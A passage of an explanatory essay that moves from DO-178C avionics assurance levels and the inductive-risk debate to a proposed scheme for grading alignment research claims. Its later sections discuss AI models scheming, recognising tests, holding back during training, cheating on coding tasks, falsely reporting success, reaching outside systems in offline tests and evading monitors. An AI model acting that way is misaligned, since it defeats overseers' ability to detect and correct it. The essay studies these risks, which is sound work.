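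According to draft slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, at level C or below. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. They expected publication in mid-2026, but ELISA's slides in June gave the date as the end of the year.

The FAA is concerned that the standard focuses too much on how a team develops a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants developers to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. Critics of DO-178C similarly object that it emphasizes the development process more than the software.

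Measuring a network's failure rate through testing may be practical at the lower levels. If a network makes one important decision per flight hour, showing with 99% confidence that it meets the limit for a major failure condition takes about 460,000 realistic test cases without a failure. For a catastrophic condition, such testing is as impractical as it is for ordinary software. Ordinary level A software relies instead on detailed evidence of correctness, which a network lacks.

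Research on level A has nevertheless begun. In July 2026, the FAA published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study by researchers at GE that uses the Overarching Properties in place of DO-178C's list of objectives. Its publication does not mean that the FAA has approved such a system for flight.

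## Should a claim need stronger evidence when being wrong costs more?

DO-178C requires more evidence about software when a fault could do more harm. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether the same should apply to scientific claims. They use Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

### Rudner's argument

The best-known argument that they should comes from Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It has four premises:

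1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, ethically.

Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements to do science, because they can't avoid deciding when the evidence is sufficient. Others had already pointed out that values affect which problems scientists choose and that scientists have biases. Rudner thought those arguments were weak, because a critic could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science and that good scientists try to suppress their biases.

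If tests make it 99% likely that a batch of medicine contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and 99% likely that a batch of belt buckles is sound, a manufacturer could reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the medicine. The two products are Rudner's examples. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question that way.

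### Jeffrey's reply

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the first premise. He argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus, which a doctor might want to give to children and a vet to pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is free of active virus could be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so there is no single answer to how much harm an error would do. If a scientist applies the doctor's stricter standard to everyone, the vet has to do without a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Setting a standard for a scientific law is harder still, because people will use the law in many different decisions.

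Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, also on inconclusive evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. His answer is not very satisfying, since the scientist still has to write down a number. Even so, a doctor and a vet can both use a slightly wrong probability, whereas "accepted" is only useful to readers who share the scientist's standard of evidence.

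In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

### Choices inside a study

Jeffrey's division of labour works only if scientists can estimate the probability without making value judgements. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often can't. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

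Researchers have to choose a level of statistical significance, which is the rate of false alarms they will tolerate. Suppose a chemical's true effect is twice the standard error, the typical size of chance variation. A one-sided test at the 5% level will miss the effect 36% of the time, and one at the 1% level will miss it 63% of the time. The choice depends on whether the unnecessary regulation caused by false alarms is worse than the lack of regulation caused by missed effects. A larger study would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

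Next, someone has to classify the data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists re-examined its slides of rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three evaluations gave different numbers of tumours for the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally stop a pathologist's preferences from favouring one group, but it couldn't here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

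The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold or that the study was too small to detect the harm. With only 50 rats at each dose, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no extra cases even if the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

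This is a strong objection to Jeffrey, because a regulator who receives only the final probability can't tell how the pathologists treated borderline slides. Researchers could reduce the problem by reporting the result under each reasonable classification, but only for choices they notice and have time to describe. Hicks, Magnus and Wright defend a similar position in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) against Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to be free of values. They argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

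Douglas thinks the consequences of a mistake should affect only how much evidence a scientist requires. Values do not count as evidence, so wanting dioxin to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. The consequences hardly matter when a mistake is very unlikely or would affect nothing outside the field.

### The acceptance threshold

Decision theory turns "strong enough" into a number. Suppose acting on a claim gains G if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, compared with not acting. If the claim has probability p of being true, the expected result of acting is

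pG − (1 − p)L.

This is above zero only when

p > L/(L + G).

| Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Highest acceptable chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times | 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| 999 times | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |

Jeffrey used the example of skating on a frozen lake. If the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice will hold, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, it makes sense to skate, because the 0.8 chance that the ice holds is above the 0.5 needed to break even. If falling in would be nine times as bad as skating is good, the skater would need a 0.9 chance to break even and should stay off the ice.

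Pauker and Kassirer proposed the same rule for medicine in 1975, although doctors have not used it widely. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, so this is L/(L + G) with H in place of L and B in place of G.

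Medicine also shows why the cost of a mistake can't set the threshold alone. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it isn't very probable, because untreated malaria can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy, because it is very toxic. G therefore has to include any harm that acting would prevent. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a history of cold fusion research, applies the same point to scientists who dismiss an unlikely idea, since the harm can be missing something good. A claim needs a higher probability when being wrong costs more, if the benefit of being right stays the same.

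The threshold applies to the probability after all the evidence is in, so how strong the new evidence must be also depends on how plausible the claim was before. If being wrong would do 999 times as much harm as being right would do good, the odds in favour of the claim have to reach 999 to 1. A claim that starts at even odds needs evidence that is 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, but one that starts at 9 to 1 needs evidence only 111 times as likely.

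### When another check is worth its price

Suppose a company is 95% sure of a claim. Acting on it will gain $1 million if it is true and lose $9 million if it is false. The threshold for acting is 90%, so the company should act if it can't learn anything more. Acting carries a 5% chance of losing $9 million, which is an expected loss of $450,000. A perfect check would prevent all of that loss, so no check can be worth more. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* calls this upper limit the expected value of perfect information.

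A real check might catch 80% of false claims and never reject a true one. It would prevent $360,000 of the expected loss, so the company should buy it if it costs less than that. If it also rejected 5% of true claims, the company would lose $47,500 in missed gains, and the check would be worth only $312,500. Delay also reduces a check's value. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, a study of whether to fund a larger medical trial, calculates the value of further research after subtracting both the money spent and the losses from delay.

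Higher stakes usually justify more checking. If the possible loss doubles to $18 million, the value of the original check doubles to $720,000. But at $99 million the same check is worth nothing by itself. The threshold for acting is now 99%, and passing the check raises the probability only from 95% to 98.96%, so the company shouldn't act with or without the check. As *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out, a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what the doctor does.

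Two such checks could still be worth buying together. If the second also catches 80% of the false claims that reach it, a claim that passes both is 99.8% likely to be true, and the pair is worth $752,000. If the second catches only half of them, because it tends to miss the same mistakes as the first, the pair is worth $455,000. Someone who evaluated the checks one at a time might reject both. This is a reason to require checks in sets, as DO-178C does, although its committee left no record of a calculation like this for the sets it chose.

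### What the rule needs and often lacks

#### A trustworthy probability

A very high threshold is useful only if people can trust very small probabilities of error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why they often can't. A report may put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, then

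P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall probability of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

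Almost any other probability is higher than the report's estimate of one in a billion, so allowing for a flaw is likely to raise the probability of a catastrophe, though it could in principle lower it. A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. With the same numbers, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall probability of a catastrophe falls to about two in a billion. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume such independence.

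Some statisticians prefer Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which needs no probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the company's case, it would forbid acting on any claim that could be false. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an opponent trying to do as much damage as possible. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

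#### A bounded loss

As L grows, L/(L + G) approaches 1. If the loss is infinite, only certainty is enough, and if doing nothing could also lead to an infinite loss, the rule gives no answer.

Physicists met a milder form of this problem when they reviewed whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the reviewers as declining to decide what probability would be acceptable, which is roughly the division of labour Jeffrey recommended. The physicist Adrian Kent criticised them for seeming to offer a limit of about one in 10,000 as a comfortable margin. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Before the rule can give a threshold, someone has to decide how to value those generations, which more physics can't settle.

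#### A known effect for each check

Doctors can often measure how many sick people a test detects and how many healthy people it wrongly flags. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* uses those two rates to calculate when a test is worth doing and when to treat without testing. Nobody has comparable figures for most of DO-178C's objectives. A company may know what an independent review costs, but it can't calculate the loss the review prevents without knowing how many dangerous mistakes reviewers catch.

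### Categories instead of numbers

Fixed levels let engineers grade evidence without agreeing on the price of a life or the probability of a coding error. They only have to agree whether a failure would be, for example, major or hazardous. The authorities make the value judgement once, in public, and a company can't quietly lower the standard when its results are disappointing. Rudner mainly worried that scientists who ignored their value judgements would make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and published levels help to prevent that.

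DO-178C also avoids much of Jeffrey's objection. Engineers assign a level to software with a known function on a particular aircraft, so they know what depends on it, while a scientist who publishes a general result usually doesn't.

But categories discard information. The FAA puts a failure that kills two people in the same class as one that kills 300. A failure that kills one person can go in the class below, where the maximum allowed probability is 100 times higher. The levels also mostly ignore the benefit of acting, except where regulators make allowances, as they do for small aircraft. And they set the same objectives for a routine program written by an experienced team as for a novel one written by beginners, although the beginners' program is more likely to contain mistakes.

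People can also keep using a category after forgetting the reason for it, if there ever was one. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that said there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, which had become established without rigid theoretical justification. Djulbegovic and colleagues found a similar problem in guidelines on blood clots. Many treat a five-year recurrence risk above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but it isn't clear how anyone calculated the boundaries.

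### A probable claim and a well-checked one

Two claims can be equally probable even if people have checked one much more thoroughly. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability. Probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow won't be windy, which lowers the probability of wind but increases the weight of the evidence about it.

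Suppose two claims are each 95% likely to be true. Nobody has tested the first, but 95% of similar claims have turned out to be true, and a cheap experiment would settle it. The second has passed every test anyone can think of, and the remaining doubt is about something no one knows how to test. If the company in the earlier example has to act today, it should treat the two claims alike. If it can wait, it should run the experiment on the first claim and act on the second.

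Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, sets a stricter standard for checking a claim. A claim passes a severe test only if the data fit it and would very probably have fit it less well if it were false. Suppose a researcher tests 20 useless drugs at the 5% level and publishes only the best result. There is a 64% chance that at least one drug will appear to work, so the published result is poor evidence that the drug works, even if the data fit that claim well.

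Mayo argues against researchers who measure evidence by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. In an example she takes from them, a single white swan rules out the hypothesis that all swans are black. The rival hypothesis that 90% of swans are white then looks far better, but one swan is hardly a test of it. Many Bayesians reply that once the data are in, the severity of the test shouldn't affect how strong the evidence is. Either way, anyone who wants to rely on a result has good reason to ask how many other results the researcher left out.

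A DO-178C level is closer to a record of checking than to a probability. Even that record can mislead, because some checks have little chance of finding anything. In Gay and colleagues' experiments, some tests achieved the highest possible MC/DC but found almost none of the faults, so by Mayo's standard a program that passed them would hardly have been tested.

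## Could alignment research claims be given levels?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies use it to decide how to train a model, how closely to monitor it and whether to release it. A false claim can do very little harm or a great deal, depending on who acts on it. AI agents do a growing share of this research, so people have many more claims to check.

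### Errors that nobody notices

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could build a convincing but badly wrong case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

In one possible plan, people and the current generation of agents work out how to align the next generation. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

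Nobody can safely test a powerful model by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as how honestly the model answers test questions, or how well their methods work on weaker models they have trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge what those results mean for the powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues think that people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. Agents that learn from human feedback will pick up the same flaws, and because training discourages the mistakes people notice, the remaining ones will tend to be those that people miss.

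In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment research, the correction may come too late, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

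Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

#### Ten correct papers and one wrong conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave.

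Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that a harmless model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then

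0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.101.

The odds that the model is scheming are (0.2/0.8) × 0.101, or about 0.025. That is a probability of about 2.5%, 100 times the first estimate. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would hardly change the probability, but research that cut the doubt about the theory from 10% to 1% would reduce it to about 0.3%.

#### How strong the argument is

Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail: the agents might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model. Their argument also depends on human judgement being unreliable on questions that matter to the assessment, which seems likely, and on real-world feedback coming too late. The second assumption is convincing for a model that could do irreversible harm, but less so for current models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy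 to catch, because the models' intentions often appear in their written reasoning.

The evidence that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research is thin. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These figures show that models produce bad work, but they count only bad work that people caught, so they don't measure how much reviewers miss.

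A recent case at Anthropic, which makes Claude, is closer to the problem. Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The mistake was fairly easy to correct, partly because nobody had made an irreversible decision based on the original count of three.

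### What companies grade now

AI companies already grade models. METR lists safety policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. These policies commonly set capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate AI research or to help develop biological weapons, and commit the company to more analysis or stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. Like DO-178C, they require more when the potential harm is greater. But they grade the model rather than individual claims about it, and two claims about the same model may need very different amounts of evidence.

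Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes closer to grading claims. It divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, several of them worded by how likely something is. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour across the board, and which nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. It has four supporting claims:

| Basis for the judgement | Chance of such misalignment |
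|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training processes designed to cause problems | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained these particular models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Anthropic's alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Four moderate judgements can together justify "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent. If Anthropic's tests can't detect well-hidden misalignment, they could have missed it in both the earlier and the new models, and two of the four judgements would be wrong for the same reason.

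The wording grades how probable each claim is, but it doesn't specify how thoroughly someone should have checked the claim, given the consequences if it were false.

#### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker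 than the published evidence suggested.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different question. Anthropic had argued in February, based partly on a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

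In both cases, METR thought the conclusion was probably right but the evidence for it was too weak. Anthropic and METR had no agreed standard for how much evidence a claim like this needed. A system of levels would set that standard before the company did the work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the field isn't ready for this kind of verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. For example, a company may report good results on alignment benchmarks, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first.

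This is a good reason not to write a detailed standard yet. A rough one might still help, because researchers would have to say what depends on their claims, and that would make vague claims harder to get away with. The first version of DO-178 had only three categories.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Some alignment researchers already divide settings into two grades. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an assurance case for an AI research agent. It defines a low-stakes setting as one where a few bad decisions can do only a little harm.

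More precisely, let ρ be the most harm that one decision can do, and let k be the number of decisions the model makes before the company retrains it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at risk. If a bad decision costs at most $1,000 and the company retrains after every 500 decisions, a model that suddenly goes wrong can do at most $500,000 of damage before the company corrects it. That is tolerable for a company with billions at stake. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining more often won't help.

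In the example, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Its developers send it a question, and it works for about 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win.

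The case has four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
- Its error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
- The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues say that the last two claims fail when the stakes are high. The fourth fails by definition, and the third fails because continued training corrects a mistake only after the agent has made it, which is too late if one mistake is enough to cause serious harm.

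The chance of harm depends heavily on how many errors are needed to cause it. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, so that one bad action is expected. The chance of sabotaging the research is 63% if one bad action is enough, but about one in nine million if it takes ten.

But the same average error rate could come from an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and takes only bad actions in the other. The chance of ten bad actions in a run is then one in 1,000, about 9,000 times higher than if errors were independent. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre after each run to make it harder for the agent to coordinate its actions over time, but this doesn't prevent errors from clustering within a run.

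The outline treats producing the research as low-stakes. The stakes rise when someone uses the paper to argue that a powerful new model is safe, so it makes sense to grade claims by how people use them rather than by where or how they were produced.

### A scheme for grading claims

The following scheme is modelled on DO-178C, but the scheme's levels, examples and numbers are invented for illustration. The five steps are to list the decisions that rest on a claim, classify the worst result if the claim is false, set the claim's level, gather the evidence and independent checks for that level, and regrade the claim whenever someone uses it for something new.

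#### Listing the decisions

Suppose a company has three research claims:

| Short name | Claim | Decision that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie signal | A certain pattern appears inside a model when it lies | Which experiments to do next |
| Monitor | A cheap monitor catches 95% of sabotage attempts by the company's AI agents | Whether to use it in place of a more expensive monitor |
| Deployment | A new model is not scheming | Whether to let it run much of the company's research with little supervision |

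The lie signal is an exploratory result from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

The scheme grades each use of a claim separately, which avoids most of Jeffrey's objection about not knowing who will use a result. A published paper would have no claim level until somebody relied on it, and whoever relied on it would be responsible for getting it graded.

Informal uses are harder to catch. A manager who has heard about the lie signal might trust a model's answers a little more and never record this as a decision. The company could at least require every formal safety assessment to list the claims it depends on.

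#### Classing the worst result

The next step is to ask what could happen if the company relies on the claim and it is false.

| Claim level | Worst result if the claim is false |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic harm that nobody can undo |
| B | Serious harm, or the loss of an important protection against catastrophe |
| C | Limited harm that people would notice and could repair |
| D | Wasted research time |

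A false claim about the lie signal would waste a few weeks of experiments, so that claim is level D. If the monitor is worse than the company thinks, an agent could sabotage important work without anyone noticing, so the monitor claim is level B. Level C might be enough if engineers also review all of the agents' work and would catch the sabotage in time. The deployment claim is level A.

Authors have reasons to choose a lower level. It means less work and fewer delays, and people who have designed a system may believe it is safer than it is. Boeing rated MCAS too low because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly. Somebody else could assign the level, as safety engineers do for software teams, but a grader who works for the same company shares its interest in releasing the model on time. An outside grader who is unaffected by delays has little reason to avoid a level that is too high.

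Even an impartial grader can overlook a danger. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, it pointed out that Anthropic had considered the effects of full automation but had missed the possibility that AI could speed up the work substantially before then. This is similar to leaving a failure condition out of an aircraft's hazard assessment. Publishing the list of possible results would let outsiders add to it.

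#### When most claims reach the top level

DO-178C's worst-case rule, applied literally to research, would assign level A to every paper used in an overall safety assessment, because each paper contributes to the decision to deploy.

Moving every claim that a safety assessment cites up to level A would remove most of the saving from grading. Suppose a company has 1,000 claims, and checking one takes 20 person-days at level A and an average of two at the other levels. With 50 claims at level A, checking takes 2,900 person-days, compared with 20,000 if all 1,000 were at level A. If a safety assessment cites 600 claims, including those 50, and all 600 are checked at level A, the total rises to 12,800 person-days and the saving falls from about 86% to 36%.

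Aviation engineers deal with a similar problem by allowing lower levels for independent parts. A company could treat lines of evidence the same way and allow a paper to stay below level A if the assessment would still hold without it.

Any one of the ten papers on scheming could be false without much effect on the conclusion, but if the theory they share is false, all ten fail. The theory should therefore be at level A, like requirements that two channels share on an aircraft, while the individual papers can be at level B or C.

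This could also restore much of the saving. If the 600 cited papers depend on 30 shared assumptions, checking those assumptions at level A takes 600 person-days. Checking all 1,000 claims at the lower levels takes another 2,000, for a total of 2,600.

However, somebody has to find the shared assumptions. People can easily notice that two papers use the same interpretability method, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that many other connections will be unknown. They also warn that a new ability could suddenly connect previously separate results. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once. An assessment based on fewer papers would be easier to check for shared assumptions, but if an AI agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice.

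#### What evidence each level requires

Each level could add to the requirements of the one below it:

| Claim level | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| D | The data and code, and a list of every analysis the researchers tried | The authors |
| C | A prediction written before the experiment, and tests of other explanations | A colleague who did not work on it |
| B | The same result from a different method, and proof that the test detects known problems | A separate team that tries to prove the claim false |
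| A | A written argument from the result to the decision, and a second line of evidence with different assumptions | An outside organisation with full access and the right to publish |

For the lie signal, the authors only need to keep good records. The list of analyses matters even at level D, because a researcher who looks at thousands of patterns will find some that match lying by chance.

The monitor claim needs more evidence. Suppose the company staged 200 sabotage attempts, and the cheap monitor caught 190 while the expensive one caught 194. This two-percentage-point difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. It would take roughly 800 attempts for the same difference to reach two standard errors. But even a large test would provide little evidence if the staged attempts were too easy. At level B, a separate team would therefore design and run its own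 attempts to get past the monitor. This is practical. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, later did the same at OpenAI, also successfully.

For the deployment claim, the researchers would also have to explain why good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour after release, and someone outside the company would have to assess that explanation.

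##### No agreed requirements

Reviewers can check avionics code against its requirements, but research has no equivalent, because researchers run experiments to find answers they don't already know.

Researchers can still write down beforehand what they will measure and what result would count against the claim. A reviewer can then compare the finished work with that plan, rerun the analysis and check the code. A reviewer who did this with Anthropic's staff survey would probably have found the missing answer that the company had counted as a "no". But comparing the work with its plan could not resolve METR's more serious objection, that such a small survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk, however carefully anyone counts the answers.

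So a claim level would protect better against mistakes in carrying out a study than against mistakes in interpreting it. DO-178C has a similar weakness with wrong requirements, but the problem is worse for alignment research because interpretation is often the hardest part.

#### Whether AI reviewers are independent

With so many claims to check, companies will want AI models to do much of the reviewing. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents with the same weights, training data or training process are likely to make related mistakes. A second copy of Claude is therefore barely a different reviewer. Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. This may help find mistakes, but it shouldn't count as independent evidence about whether Claude models are safe.

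Asking the same model repeatedly has limited value too. In the debate outline, a specially trained version of the model checks the agent's final paper in several separate debates, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate misses an error 20% of the time, and the misses are independent, all five of five debates will miss only 0.03% of errors. But if the model cannot recognise one error in ten, at least 10% will get through, however many debates there are. Buhl and colleagues accept that papers containing only true but subtly misleading statements might pass.

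A model from another company would be better, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same errors would be safer than assuming that they are independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. Suppose the first team hides 200 errors and two AI reviewers each miss 20. If their misses were independent, about two errors would get past both reviewers. If 12 get past both, the second reviewer has caught only 40% of the errors the first missed, although it caught 90% of all the errors.

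Hidden errors of this kind may be easier to find than natural ones, so the results would probably overstate how well the reviewers catch errors. The exercise would still be more informative than noting that the reviewers were different models.

Reviewers who think differently can still miss the same error if they work from the same material. Anthropic's search for incidents left out some relevant transcripts, so a second reviewer would not have found the fourth incident by rereading the same 141,000 transcripts, however carefully.

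##### Outside reviewers

Anthropic already sends some of its most important conclusions to outside reviewers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models taking harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report.

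Not all of these arrangements would meet the requirements for level A. Jurkovic and colleagues based their "relatively lightweight" review entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or remove any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had far more access for a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the removal and freely share its main conclusions about risk. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

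Cotra wants investigators to publish as much evidence as possible, because otherwise outsiders can't tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Aviation regulators also rely on confidential documents, but they can refuse to certify an aircraft, while METR has no power to stop a release.

#### When the evidence for level A doesn't exist

The most serious objection to the scheme is that no one may be able to produce the evidence level A requires. A company could write "show that the model is not scheming" in a table without knowing how to do it.

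Testing alone won't be enough, because a long run of successful tests is good evidence only if the tests resemble real use. A scheming model might behave well whenever it detects a test, in which case the number of successful tests would hardly matter. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report, saying that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Theoretical arguments aren't ready either. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their outline could not yet support a strong argument for alignment. One major gap was that nobody knew how to show that a model wasn't holding back during training to keep certain behaviours from being reinforced. In a newer paper, Bowkis and colleagues say there has been little progress on training agents to do well at research tasks that people can't judge reliably.

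A company in this position could decide not to deploy the model, or it could use the model in a way that lowers the stakes, such as keeping it in an isolated datacentre and limiting what one bad action can do. The second option is like redesigning an aircraft so that no single program can cause a crash.

It could also rely on the claim that the models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, which was the main reason Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low. Evidence about a model's abilities is easier to gather than evidence about its goals, although a scheming model might hide some of its abilities. But this argument weakens as models become more capable, and at some point it will no longer work.

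The company might instead lower the requirements for level A until it can meet them. Aviation authorities did something slightly similar when they settled for evidence about how developers had built the software, but they could learn from decades of service in which most failures were not fatal. There may not be that much time to refine a standard for AI, so it should state clearly when even the best available evidence is not good enough. Any company that wanted to release a model would dislike such a finding, and companies might abandon a voluntary scheme the first time it produced one.

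#### How much of the checking AI could do

An argument known as automation collapse suggests that people would still do much of the level A work even with better AI models.

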